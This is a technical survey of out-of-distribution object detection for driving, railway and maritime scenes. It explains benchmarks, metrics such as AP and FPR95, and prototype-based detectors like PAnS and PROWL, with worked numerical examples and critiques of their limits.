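# Detecting unusual objects from visual features: prototypes, feature density and their limits

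## The task, the test sets and the scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) object detection is the task of finding objects in an image that belong to none of the classes a system was built to recognise. Much of the research concerns driving. The software in a car typically labels the street ahead using a short list of known classes. The usual list comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from European cities, and has 19 classes, including road, person, car and vegetation. Deer, sofas and lost crates are not on the list, so they are OOD objects. Many researchers call such objects anomalies and the search for them anomaly segmentation.

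In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) showed a street scene containing a tiger to a segmentation network that was state-of-the-art at the time. The network labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence.

A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel one class from a fixed list, even if the object belongs to none of them. Its last layer has one output per class, and for each pixel it computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, which yields probabilities that always total 100%. Suppose a toy network has only the classes person, vegetation and road, and gives a pixel on a deer's flank logits of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Logits of 0, −2 and −3 would suggest that the pixel fits every class much worse, yet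 they give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that the largest raw logit separates unusual objects from ordinary ones better than the largest probability does.

Labelling an unusual object as road is more dangerous than labelling it as a pedestrian, because a car would at least brake for a pedestrian. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) shows an image in which a network labelled two storage crates almost entirely as road. The network's confidence dropped on the crates, so a simple confidence check exposed them. Confidence does not always drop, however, and the paper also shows a flooded road that the network labelled as road with fairly high confidence, and an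 auto-rickshaw that it labelled as a car and that stood out no more than the real cars nearby.

### Alarms, maps and objects

The simplest detector gives one anomaly score for the whole image. This is of limited use to a car, because its planning software needs the location of an unusual object, such as a lost crate. A pixel map provides that location. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, define the detector as a function that takes an image of H × W pixels and returns H × W real numbers, one anomaly score per pixel. A threshold then classifies each pixel as anomalous or not. An object detector goes further and returns separate objects, each marked by a box around it or by a mask, which is the set of pixels that make up the object.

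Angus and colleagues adapted several methods for detecting unusual images to detect unusual pixels instead. The methods' inventors had reported whole-image scores of about 0.95 and above, where 1 is perfect. All of the methods did much worse per pixel, and their ranking changed. Angus and colleagues suspect the cause is shadows, partly hidden objects and distant objects, which affect a few pixels without changing the result for a whole image. False alarms also occurred along the boundaries between classes.

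Looking for unusual objects adds the problem of background. In image classification, the picture usually shows one thing, and the detector has to decide whether it belongs to a known class. A street scene also contains mountains, water and street lights, which fit none of the 19 classes but are not the objects the detector is meant to find. Flagging everything outside the known classes is therefore correct by definition but useless in practice. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Finding Dino* with PROWL, a detector that compares image features with stored examples of the known classes. For railway scenes they listed six classes, such as rail, platform and person, and the pixel version of PROWL flagged vegetation and buildings. For scenes at sea they listed only sky and water, and the problem largely disappeared because everything else there is an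 obstacle.

Adding a "background" class to the network does not solve this. Hendrycks and colleagues used the probability of such a class as an anomaly score and got poor results. People have to decide which objects are relevant for each application, and the labels in a test set record that decision. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues mark mountains, water and street lights as "void" and leave those pixels out of the scoring. They also admit that some classes are not clearly defined, since it is hard to say whether a van or a rickshaw is a car.

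### Patches, feature vectors and cosine similarity

Feature-based methods in this field don't compare raw pixels but pass the image through an encoder, a neural network that cuts it into small square patches and returns a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each patch. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study of image forgery, reports that three versions of the encoder DINOv3 use patches of 16 × 16 pixels and return 384, 768 or 1,024 numbers per patch, depending on the encoder's size. An image of 1280 × 720 pixels therefore becomes a grid of 80 × 45, or 3,600 vectors.

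In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained an image encoder without labels, aiming for features that serve many tasks with no further training. PROWL uses DINOv2 this way, with its weights frozen. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents the successor to DINOv2, also tests its patch features frozen and compares them with those of encoders such as SigLIP 2, which were trained on pairs of images and text. The training data matters for language-guided detection, because an encoder trained on images alone offers no direct way to compare a patch with a word.

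The feature grid is coarse, so a crate ten pixels wide shares its patch with the asphalt around it, and the patch's feature vector describes a mixture of the two. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) lists the loss of small objects as one drawback of working in feature space.

The usual way to compare two feature vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

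The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In a simplified example with vectors of three numbers, the stored vector for road is (3, 4, 0) and the one for vegetation is (0, 5, 0). A new patch of asphalt has the vector (4, 3, 0). Its similarity to road is (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and its similarity to vegetation is 15 / 25 = 0.60. A patch on the deer has the vector (0, 3, 4), which gives 0.48 for road and 0.60 for vegetation. Subtracting each patch's highest similarity from 1 gives a simple anomaly score, which is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 for the asphalt and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for the deer.

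The length of a vector does not affect this similarity, so doubling the asphalt vector to (8, 6, 0) leaves its similarity to road at 0.96. With straight-line distance, the doubled asphalt vector would be 5.4 from the road vector and the deer vector only 5.1, so the deer would count as closer to road than the asphalt does.

### What the methods need

Three words recur in descriptions of these detectors, and authors do not use them alike.

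The clearest term is "training-free", which means that nobody adjusts any network's weights for the task. PROWL's matching step is training-free in this sense, but it still depends on human labels. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues take between 5 and 20 sample objects per known class, use hand-made masks to pick out the features of each, and store the averages as prototypes. PROWL stands for "PRototype-based OOD detection Without Labels", but "Without Labels" describes only how the encoder was trained.

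*Finding Dino* mostly uses "zero-shot" to mean that a system works in a new setting without training on data from it. The paper also applies the term to Maskomaly, a rival detector that runs on a segmentation network trained on the Cityscapes labels. Maskomaly is zero-shot at most in the sense that nobody trained it further to find anomalies.

"Unsupervised" is the least consistently used of the three terms. Blum and colleagues apply it to any method that sees no OOD objects in training, even a network trained on thousands of labelled street scenes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues call the same kind of method supervised. The detector in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) falls between the two usages. It redraws the street from the predicted labels and looks for places where the redrawn image differs from the photograph. Its training includes no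 unexpected objects, only imitations made by swapping the labels of known ones, but it relies on labelled scenes throughout.

DenseHybrid learns from class labels and from negative data, which are images of objects outside the known classes, pasted into the training scenes. It is therefore not unsupervised in either sense.

| Method family | Pretraining images | Masks of known classes | Labelled training | Negative data | Text |
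|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores of a segmentation network | Often | Full training set | Yes | No | No |
| Prototypes on a frozen encoder (PROWL) | 142 million, unlabelled | 5–20 objects per class | No | No | No |
| Density of a segmentation network's features | Often | Full training set | Yes | No | No |
| Image resynthesis | Often | Full training set | Yes | No | No |
| Hybrid detection (DenseHybrid) | Often | Full training set | Yes | Yes | No |
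| Language-guided detection | Image–text pairs | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes |

### The road test sets

Public photographs of strange things on roads are scarce, so a handful of test sets carry most of the published results.

| Test set | Size | Unusual objects | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 60 images | Real | Public |
| AnomalyTrack (RoadAnomaly21) | 100 test, 10 validation | Real | Hidden |
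| ObstacleTrack (RoadObstacle21) | 327 test, 30 validation | Real | Hidden |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 test, 30 validation | Pasted | Hidden |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 test, 100 validation | Real | Hidden |
| LostAndFound | 1,068 test frames, 1,036 for training and validation | Real | Public |
| StreetHazards | 1,500 test, 5,125 training, 1,031 validation | 3D models in simulated scenes | Public |

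Lis and colleagues assembled RoadAnomaly from web images of animals, rocks, lost tyres and construction equipment on or near roads, with the objects outlined by hand. It has only sixty images, which is why *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) leaves it out of its main experiments. Shoeb and colleagues leave it out because the camera height and viewpoint differ too much from those in Cityscapes.

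AnomalyTrack is based on RoadAnomaly. Chan and colleagues removed the poor images, corrected labels and added 68 new photographs. The anomalies may appear anywhere in the frame. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, reports that 32 images were carried over from the older set. AnomalyTrack's labels are hidden, but an earlier version of the labels is public for nearly a third of its test photographs.

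ObstacleTrack has a narrower task, which is to detect anything on the road that a car must not drive over. Only the road surface and what stands on it count towards the score. The 31 types of obstacle include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and some obstacles were photographed at night or in snow. The obstacles are small, and OOD pixels make up 0.12% of all pixels in ObstacleTrack, compared with 13.83% in AnomalyTrack.

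For the older LostAndFound set, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, recorded 112 stereo video sequences with 37 types of obstacle in the road. They labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in total. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. The labels cover only free road and obstacles, and the obstacles include children and bicycles, which Cityscapes treats as known. Chan and colleagues therefore removed the images containing them and called the remainder LostAndFound-NoKnown. Blum and colleagues also removed these images, and labelled the rest of each remaining image to make Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

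For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues pasted objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes images. This easily produces a thousand test scenes, but a pasted cow has the wrong lighting and sometimes the wrong orientation. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a detector can detect signs of pasting instead of the cow itself. Shoeb and colleagues add that methods trained on negative data learn from images made in much the same way. Blum and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and offer the real photographs in Fishyscapes Lost & Found as a check.

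Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards to keep light and shadow consistent between the unusual objects and their surroundings. They placed 250 3D models, from kangaroos to grandfather clocks, in a driving simulator and rendered each scene afresh. They acknowledge that the objects' sizes and positions may not be realistic. The streets are also simulated, and the dataset has 12 training classes, compared with 19 in Cityscapes. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy, which has more varied weather and driving situations.

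Blum and colleagues explain that labels are hidden because, if both the normal data and the unusual objects were public, a high score could come from a classifier that had learned those particular objects rather than from a detector of unfamiliar objects in general.

### AP, FPR95, IoU and F1

Once a threshold is in place, every pixel falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an OOD pixel that the detector flags, a false positive (FP) a normal pixel that it flags, a false negative (FN) an OOD pixel that it misses, and a true negative (TN) a normal pixel that it leaves alone. The common measures follow:

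- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged pixels that are OOD
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of OOD pixels that the detector finds
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal pixels that it flags
- IoU (intersection over union) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Average precision (AP), which many papers call AUPR or AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector finds 95% of OOD pixels.

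Imagine an image of ten pixels, three OOD and seven normal. Two detectors rank the pixels from most to least suspicious:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | OOD | OOD | normal | normal | normal | OOD | normal |
| Detector B | normal | OOD | OOD | OOD | normal | normal | normal |

AP is the average of the precision values at each rank where an OOD pixel appears. For A these values are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6, so AP is 0.83. For B they are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so AP is 0.64. With only three OOD pixels, catching 95% means catching all three. A must flag six pixels to catch them, including three of the seven normal pixels, so its FPR95 is 3/7, or 43%. B must flag four, including one normal pixel, so its FPR95 is 1/7, or 14%.

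A is better on AP and B on FPR95. Real detectors differ in the same way. In Chan and colleagues' results on ObstacleTrack, a method that repaints the road surface has an AP of 52.6% and an FPR95 of 47.1%, while image resynthesis has a lower AP, 37.2%, but a much better FPR95, 4.7%. The two metrics can disagree because AP rises when there are few false positives among the highest-scoring pixels, while FPR95 depends on the OOD pixels that a detector nearly misses.

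With a threshold that flags its top four pixels, A gets two true positives and two false positives, and misses one OOD pixel. Its IoU is 2/5, or 0.40, and its F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. For a single mask, the two measures always rank results in the same order, though F1 is higher unless both are 0 or 1.

How to interpret AP and FPR95 depends on how rare OOD pixels are. A detector that scores pixels at random has an AP equal to the OOD share of non-void pixels, which is about 14% on AnomalyTrack and 0.3% on ObstacleTrack. An AP of 10% is therefore worse than random on AnomalyTrack but far better than random on ObstacleTrack. Even with a low false positive rate, most flagged pixels can be normal. ObstacleTrack has over 300 normal pixels for every OOD pixel, so at an FPR95 of 1%, fewer than a quarter of the flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle.

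Scores with the same name can also differ because researchers combine images in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues compute each measure per image and average the results to save memory. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole test set before computing the measures.

Pixel measures also give more weight to big objects, so one elephant close to the camera outweighs twenty distant crates. Chan and colleagues therefore count components as well, which are connected groups of pixels with the same label. For each true component, they combine all the predicted components that touch it. They then compute a score called sIoU by dividing the overlap between the true component and the combined prediction by their union, leaving out of the union any pixels that belong to other true components. Because of this exclusion, a prediction that covers two neighbouring crates is not penalised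 for failing to separate them. A true component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a cut-off, and a predicted component counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels lying on true objects does not exceed the same cut-off. They calculate a component F1 from these counts and average it over cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75. This test is much harsher than pixel F1. The best detector in their comparison on AnomalyTrack, which learns from negative data, has a pixel F1 of 77.4% at its best threshold and a component F1 of 34.5%.

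## Listing what is normal and building prototypes

A detector needs a description of what is normal before it can score anything as unusual. In prototype methods, this description is a list of known classes with one or more stored feature vectors for each.

### PAnS: prototypes from training

In *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes*, Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2021) presented Prototypical Anomaly Segmentation (PAnS), an early version of this idea for street scenes. Its main component is a cosine classifier, which they took from research on recognising image classes from very few examples. They say they were the first to use one to find anomalies in segmentation.

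To compute the logit for a class, an ordinary segmentation network multiplies the pixel's feature vector, entry by entry, by a weight vector for that class and adds up the products. A logit grows with the length of either vector, so it has no upper limit. PAnS divides by both lengths:

s(i, c) = (φᵢ · w_c) / (‖φᵢ‖ ‖w_c‖)

Here φᵢ is the feature vector of pixel i and w_c is the weight vector of class c. The score is now a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, and w_c serves as the prototype of the class. Nobody picks examples for it. Training on labelled scenes adjusts the prototypes together with the rest of the network, using the standard cross-entropy loss:

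loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(τ · s(i, yᵢ)) / Σ_c exp(τ · s(i, c)) ]

N is the number of pixels and yᵢ is the correct class of pixel i. The fraction is the softmax probability of the correct class, so the loss is small when that probability is near 1. The factor τ stretches the scores. Without it, training would make little progress, because with the 12 classes of StreetHazards, even a similarity of 1 to the correct class and −1 to the other eleven would give a probability of only 40%.

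To find anomalies, PAnS drops the softmax and uses the similarities directly:

anomaly score = 1 − max_c (s(i, c) + 1) / 2

This score is half of "1 minus the highest similarity", so it ranks pixels in the same order as the simple score for the deer. A pixel that matches a prototype perfectly scores 0, and one whose vector is at right angles to every prototype scores 0.5. A pixel scores near 1 only if its vector points nearly opposite to every prototype, which is possible only when the prototypes all point in much the same direction.

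The benefit of dropping softmax is clearest when a pixel resembles two known classes. Suppose a pixel on a van has a similarity of 0.85 to both car and truck. Softmax splits the probability between them, so neither gets more than 50% and the pixel looks anomalous. PAnS gives it an anomaly score of only 0.075 because the pixel is close to a known class, even if it is unclear which one.

On StreetHazards, PAnS had an FPR95 of 23.2%, compared with 28.4% for SynthCP, the best earlier method. SynthCP had a slightly better AP, at 9.3% compared with 8.8%, but both values are low. Like the resynthesis detector of Lis and colleagues, SynthCP requires an image generator, whereas PAnS needs only one pass through the segmentation network.

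Most of the improvement comes from dropping softmax rather than from the prototypes. Fontanel and colleagues compared four ways of computing the score. The softmax probability of an ordinary classifier gave an FPR95 of 33.7%. A cosine classifier with softmax lowered this by 5.8 points, and an ordinary classifier without softmax lowered it by 9.5 points, to 24.2%. The cosine classifier without softmax, which is PAnS, reached 23.2%. The large gain from dropping softmax agrees with what Hendrycks and colleagues found for raw logits. Fontanel and colleagues attribute the further one-point gain from the cosine prototypes to the fixed range of the cosine scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

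The cosine classifier did not make the network worse at segmenting the known classes. Its mean IoU on them was 54.2%, compared with 53.2% for the standard classifier. It did worse only on poles, which are thin and rare in StreetHazards, and Fontanel and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few pole pixels to form a good prototype. PAnS also gave high anomaly scores along the boundaries between known classes, such as the edge between a building and the pavement, a problem they left unsolved.

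### PROWL: prototypes from a frozen encoder

PAnS learned its prototypes from 5,125 labelled images, so a new list of classes would require new labels and retraining. PROWL, by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, avoids this training by computing the prototypes directly from the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Changing the list only requires adding or deleting stored vectors.

First, an expert lists the K classes that the system should expect where it will operate. For road scenes, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used the 19 Cityscapes classes.

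Next come the example objects and their masks, which they took from the training images of a labelled dataset, 20 per class for Cityscapes. The encoder turns an image into a grid z of feature vectors, one for each patch of 14 × 14 pixels. Multiplying the grid by an object's mask s sets every vector outside the object to zero, and averaging over the grid leaves a single vector:

p = mean(z × s)

This vector is the prototype of that one object. PROWL keeps the 20 vectors of each class separate, so the complete bank for road scenes holds 19 × 20 = 380 vectors. Silver hatchbacks and red estate cars can each have their own prototype under "car", whereas PAnS represents all cars with a single vector.

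As written, the formula divides by the number of patches in the whole grid, including the zeros outside the mask, so the prototype of a small object is much shorter than that of a large one. This doesn't matter if the next step uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. The paper describes that step as cosine similarity but writes it as a plain product of z and p. The two are equal only if both vectors have been scaled to length 1. Without the scaling, the prototypes of distant poles and traffic signs would be so short that they would rarely produce the best match.

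Averaging also blurs the differences between an object's parts. If a car has only two kinds of patch in equal numbers, paint with the vector (1, 0, 0) and window with the vector (0, 1, 0), its prototype is (0.5, 0.5, 0). That prototype has a similarity of only 0.71 to each kind of patch, even though both come from the car that produced it. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because DINOv2 uses the rest of the image when computing each patch's vector, and patches of one object tend to receive related vectors. Methods that store individual patches, or model how the features of a class vary, avoid the averaging.

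This averaging is older than PROWL. According to *DINO-KNN* (2026), PANet represented a class by the average of the features inside a mask, but it required training a network on labelled segmentation data. More recent methods use frozen encoders. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) segments a chosen object or part of an object from a single labelled example, using only DINOv3 features. It groups the patches of the new image into clusters and selects those that resemble the example's prototype.

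One example can be enough for INSID3, but PROWL may need more. To find a giraffe, a system only needs the giraffe's patches to match the giraffe prototype better than the other patches do. An anomaly detector needs a good match in its bank for every ordinary patch in the picture, including patches of shaded asphalt, wet leaves and the backs of road signs. It raises a false alarm whenever an ordinary patch has no good match.

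### From similarities to flagged pixels

For a new image, PROWL computes the feature grid and compares each patch with every prototype. The similarity of a patch to class k is its highest similarity to any of the L prototypes stored for that class:

h_k = max over l of cos(z, p_kl)

This produces one heatmap per class, which PROWL enlarges to the size of the image. Each pixel then receives the class with the highest value, and PROWL keeps that value as well:

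y = the class k with the largest h_k

v = max over k of h_k

The anomaly score is 1 minus the rescaled value of v:

w = 1 − (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

PROWL flags a pixel as OOD if w is above a threshold (0.55 by default). Otherwise the pixel keeps its class y. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues chose this default using images they had held back from the training data, and the best value differed somewhat between test sets.

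The class names do not affect the anomaly score. A pixel's similarity to a class is its highest similarity to any of that class's prototypes, so the maximum over all classes is the highest similarity to any vector in the bank. Splitting "road" into "asphalt" and "gravel" would therefore change a pixel's label but not its score, unless someone also added new examples. In PAnS, the same split would affect the score because it would give the network two prototypes instead of one.

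### Rescaling within the image

The formula for w uses the lowest and highest similarity, v_min and v_max, but Sinhamahapatra and colleagues do not specify, in the paper or its supplement, which pixels these are calculated over. As written, the equation takes them from the image being tested. In that case, the least familiar pixel always scores exactly 1 and the most familiar exactly 0, whatever the image contains.

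Three toy scenes of three pixels each illustrate the consequences:

| Scene | Highest similarities (v) | Rescaled scores (w) | Flagged at 0.55 | PROWL flags similarities below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer on a road | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0, 0.20, 1 | third pixel | 0.63 |
| Ordinary road | 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 | 0, 0.67, 1 | second and third | 0.82 |
| Crate and a stranger object | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0, 0.375, 1 | third pixel | 0.46 |

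In the first scene, PROWL correctly flags the deer, whose similarity is 0.4. The second scene contains nothing unusual, and its lowest similarity is 0.75. PROWL still flags a pixel with a similarity of 0.8, which passed as normal in the first scene, because the narrow range of similarities raises its score to 0.67. In the third scene, the crate has a similarity of only 0.6, but PROWL misses it because an even less familiar object widens the range and lowers the crate's score to 0.375.

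The last column gives the threshold on the original similarity scale. A pixel's score exceeds 0.55 if its similarity is below v_max − 0.55 × (v_max − v_min). The cut-off therefore ranges from 0.46 to 0.82 across the three scenes, although the setting stays at 0.55. A single odd pixel, perhaps from a reflection or a dirty lens, can move the cut-off for the whole image.

It also follows that pixel-level PROWL can never report that an image contains no unusual objects. At least one pixel always scores 1, which exceeds any lower threshold, unless all similarities in the image are equal, in which case the formula divides by zero. A test set in which every image contains an unusual object will not expose this fault. The object masks that PROWL can add reduce the problem, because a mask counts as OOD only if most of its pixels exceed the threshold, and a stray pixel outside all masks has no effect.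 But if the least familiar thing in an ordinary street is a parked car of an uncommon model, most of the pixels in its mask may still exceed 0.55.

The usual measures can also miss the problem. Rescaling does not change the order of the pixels within an image, so each image's AP and FPR95 stay the same, and so does the average of the per-image AP. Rescaling changes the results only when pixels from several images are ranked together, such as all those in the test set. The harmless pixel in the second scene, with a similarity of 0.8, then ranks above the crate in the third, with a similarity of 0.6.

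### Absolute scores and what they cost

The obvious fix is to skip the rescaling and use 1 − v, as in the simple score for the deer, or the equivalent PAnS score. With a threshold of 0.3 on 1 − v, the detector would flag the deer in the first scene, nothing in the second, and both objects in the third.

A fixed scale can fail when all similarities drop together, a problem that rescaling avoids. Suppose fog lowers every similarity in the first scene by 0.25, to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.15. The absolute scores become 0.35, 0.45 and 0.85, and a threshold of 0.3 flags everything, including the road. The rescaled scores are still 0, 0.20 and 1, because subtracting the same amount from all similarities doesn't change them. Real fog would not affect all pixels equally, but a new camera, dusk or an unfamiliar road surface could plausibly lower most similarities at once. This robustness is useful for PROWL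 because it has to work in new settings without training.

Using an absolute score also assumes that a similarity of 0.7 means the same thing for every class, which a frozen encoder's training doesn't guarantee. A patch of road contains only road, while a patch of fence usually also shows what is behind it, so ordinary fences will tend to match their prototypes less well than ordinary roads do. A threshold strict enough to catch a crate that looks somewhat like asphalt may therefore flag many fences. Separate thresholds for each class would help, but would require setting 19 of them.

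PAnS reduces this difficulty by training the features and the prototypes together, but this requires thousands of labelled images. The scale is still not completely fixed, because the loss depends on differences between similarities. If τ were 20, a pixel with a similarity of 0.5 to the correct class and 0.1 to one other class would already have a probability of more than 99.9% for the correct class. Training would barely move the pixel closer to its prototype, even though a similarity of 0.5 is not a close match.

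A compromise would be to keep PROWL's formula but take v_min and v_max from a collection of ordinary images instead of the image under test. The detector could then report that a road is empty, and a very strange object could no longer prevent it from detecting a moderately strange one. The collection has to come from the place where the system will work and cover its weather and lighting. These images would need no masks, but somebody would have to confirm that they contain nothing unusual, and repeat the work after a change of camera. The method would also no longer work in a new setting from a handful of examples alone.

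### How the class list defines the result

At any scale, the detector can only measure distance from the things on its list. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested how a change of setting affects PROWL by moving it from roads to railways and the sea.

| Setting | Known classes | IoU, pixels only | IoU, with object masks | F1, pixels only | F1, with object masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 6 | 8.01% | 83.29% | 14.33% | 90.38% |
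| Sea | 2 | 62.35% | 73.30% | 76.36% | 84.08% |

On the railway, the known classes were train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. The detector's IoU of 8.01% means that it got roughly eleven pixels wrong, through false alarms or misses, for each OOD pixel it correctly flagged. Most of these errors were false alarms on vegetation and buildings.

Both could have been on the list. The images and labels came from a public dataset of views from trains and trams, which Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues described in *RailSem19* (2019). The dataset has 8,500 frames from 38 countries, and one set of its labels assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, including vegetation, construction, sky, terrain and trackbed. Vegetation appears in 83% of the frames and covers roughly a fifth of the picture. Without vegetation on the list, the detector has no suitable match for one of the most common things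 beside a railway. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues say they chose the six classes for simplicity.

The labels for vegetation are also good enough to try. Zendel and colleagues had a network trained on road scenes fill in the background classes, and people then inspected the results and corrected the faults. Another source is the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Vegetation Segmentation* benchmark, which has 740 railway images in which annotators marked vegetation pixel by pixel. Ten masks from either source would match the number of examples PROWL used for the other railway classes.

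Adding object masks raised the IoU to 83.29% with the same list. The masks came from CutLER, a network that outlines foreground objects without identifying their classes. CutLER drew no masks around the distant vegetation, so PROWL did not evaluate it as an object. The vegetation's features still matched none of the six classes, and a bush close enough to the camera to receive its own mask would probably still count as OOD. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues observed this with a car in an ordinary railway image. CutLER outlined the car, and PROWL flagged it because "car" was not on the list. They conclude that a sufficiently complete list is crucial for avoiding false alarms.

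The same car would have counted as normal in the road version of PROWL. Whether it should count as normal on a railway depends on the application. RailSem19 contains more than 1,000 scenes with level crossings and 1,200 tram scenes, where cars are common. A detector for trams would therefore need "car" on its list of normal objects. The operator of a fenced high-speed line might prefer to leave it off, because the detector should flag any car there.

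The figure of 83.29% also depends on how the test images were made. No public set of railway images with unusual objects existed, so Sinhamahapatra and colleagues made their own. They chose a position in a RailSem19 image and used an image generator to replace the object there with something described in a text prompt. They then gave the same position to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects, and used its outline as the correct answer. This method only works where the image already contains an object that the generator can plausibly replace. The score also compares CutLER's outlines with those of another network, and the two sets may match each other more closely than they would match outlines drawn by a person. As with the objects pasted into Fishyscapes Static, the generated objects may differ from real ones in ways that make them easier to detect.

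At sea, pixel-level PROWL did almost as well as the version with masks. The short list of sky and water was enough because it matched the labels. In ViCoS Lab's *MaSTr1325*, the dataset that supplied the prototypes, annotators divided each image into water, sky, and a remaining category of "obstacles and environment", and excluded uncertain pixels along the edges. *LaRS* (2023), which introduced a later maritime dataset, calls the division into water, sky and obstacles the dominant approach in the field.

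Such labels make the maritime test easier than a search for the unexpected. The obstacles ViCoS Lab lists include cargo ships, sailing boats, swimmers, buoys and seagulls, all of which are to be expected near the coast. The test measures how well the features separate sky and water from everything else. It provides no evidence that PROWL could pick out a floating container among ordinary ships, because the ships also count as OOD.

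A longer list reduces false alarms but can also cause PROWL to miss dangers. If "vegetation" is on the railway list, the trees beside the track stop causing alarms, but so might a tree that has fallen across the track, because its patches look like vegetation and PROWL's formula doesn't account for where in the scene a class belongs. The same applies to a person lying on the rails, since "person" is a known class. The anomaly score alone would miss both, but PROWL would at least label their pixels correctly as vegetation or person, and another part of the system could check whether anything other than rail and trackbed lies in the train's path.

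### How many examples, and which ones

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class for road scenes. The AP was already quite good with five per class and barely improved beyond about 15. They settled on 20 for Cityscapes and found about ten sufficient for the railway and the sea, where the lists are shorter and the scenes simpler.

Needing so few labelled examples saves a lot of work. ViCoS Lab reports that labelling and checking one image took about 20 minutes, or more than 440 hours for all 1,325 images in MaSTr1325. Ten images, each with some sky and some water, would take less than three and a half hours. Masking only a single pole or fence would be faster still.

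Adding examples can do harm because PROWL uses the highest similarity in the bank, so a new prototype can raise a pixel's similarity but never lower it. A good example of wet asphalt makes wet roads look more normal, as intended, but a bad example does the same for things that should cause an alarm, and the good examples cannot offset it. If 19 road prototypes have a similarity of 0.5 to a metal crate and the twentieth has 0.85, the crate's similarity to road is 0.85. A single average over all 20 examples would have given the bad one much less weight.

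Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found such a flaw in their own bank. The car that recorded the Cityscapes images is visible at the bottom of the picture, and their examples of road included part of it, with its Mercedes logo. PROWL therefore labelled that part of the car as road, which they give as a reason to check the bank's quality. The error is harmless for the recording car, which is always in the same place, but a prototype that combines asphalt with polished metal could also make metal debris look more like road. The bank has only 20 examples per class, so a person can look through all of them before using it, which would be impossible with a full training set.

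Prototypes also depend on where their examples come from. To test European prototypes elsewhere, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues selected 20 images from the Indian Driving Dataset that showed animals and other objects outside the Cityscapes classes, and kept the Cityscapes prototype bank and the default threshold. Pixel-level PROWL reached an IoU of 26.46%, and the version with object masks reached 55.99%. PROWL found the animals, but it also flagged other things that were neither on the Cityscapes list nor meant to count as unusual. Indian streets contain banners, heaps of material and kinds of building that Cityscapes lacks, and adding more examples from European cities would not cover them. Prototypes from a few local images probably would, but twenty test images are too few to measure the improvement reliably.

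The choice of encoder also affects the bank. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used ViT-S/14, the smallest of the DINOv2 encoders. A larger encoder with the same patch size returns more numbers for each patch but the same number of patches, so it might distinguish a crate from asphalt better without locating small objects any more precisely. Vectors from different encoders are not comparable, so changing the encoder means computing all the prototypes again. The example images and their masks can be reused, so no new labelling is needed.

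## Modelling the spread of normal features

A prototype records the average of a class's feature vectors, but not how widely they scatter around that average or in which directions. Without this information, a detector can rank an ordinary object as stranger than an out-of-distribution one.

Suppose that feature vectors have only two numbers and that the normal ones lie evenly along a line from (−3, 0) to (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.2 across the line. Cars could produce this pattern if the first number depended on paint colour, which varies a lot, and the second on body shape, which varies little. The mean is (0, 0). The point (2.8, 0), near one end of the line, is normal, while (0, 1) is OOD.

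| Score | Normal point (2.8, 0) | OOD point (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the mean | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Distance to the nearest of seven stored examples | 0.2 | 1.0 |

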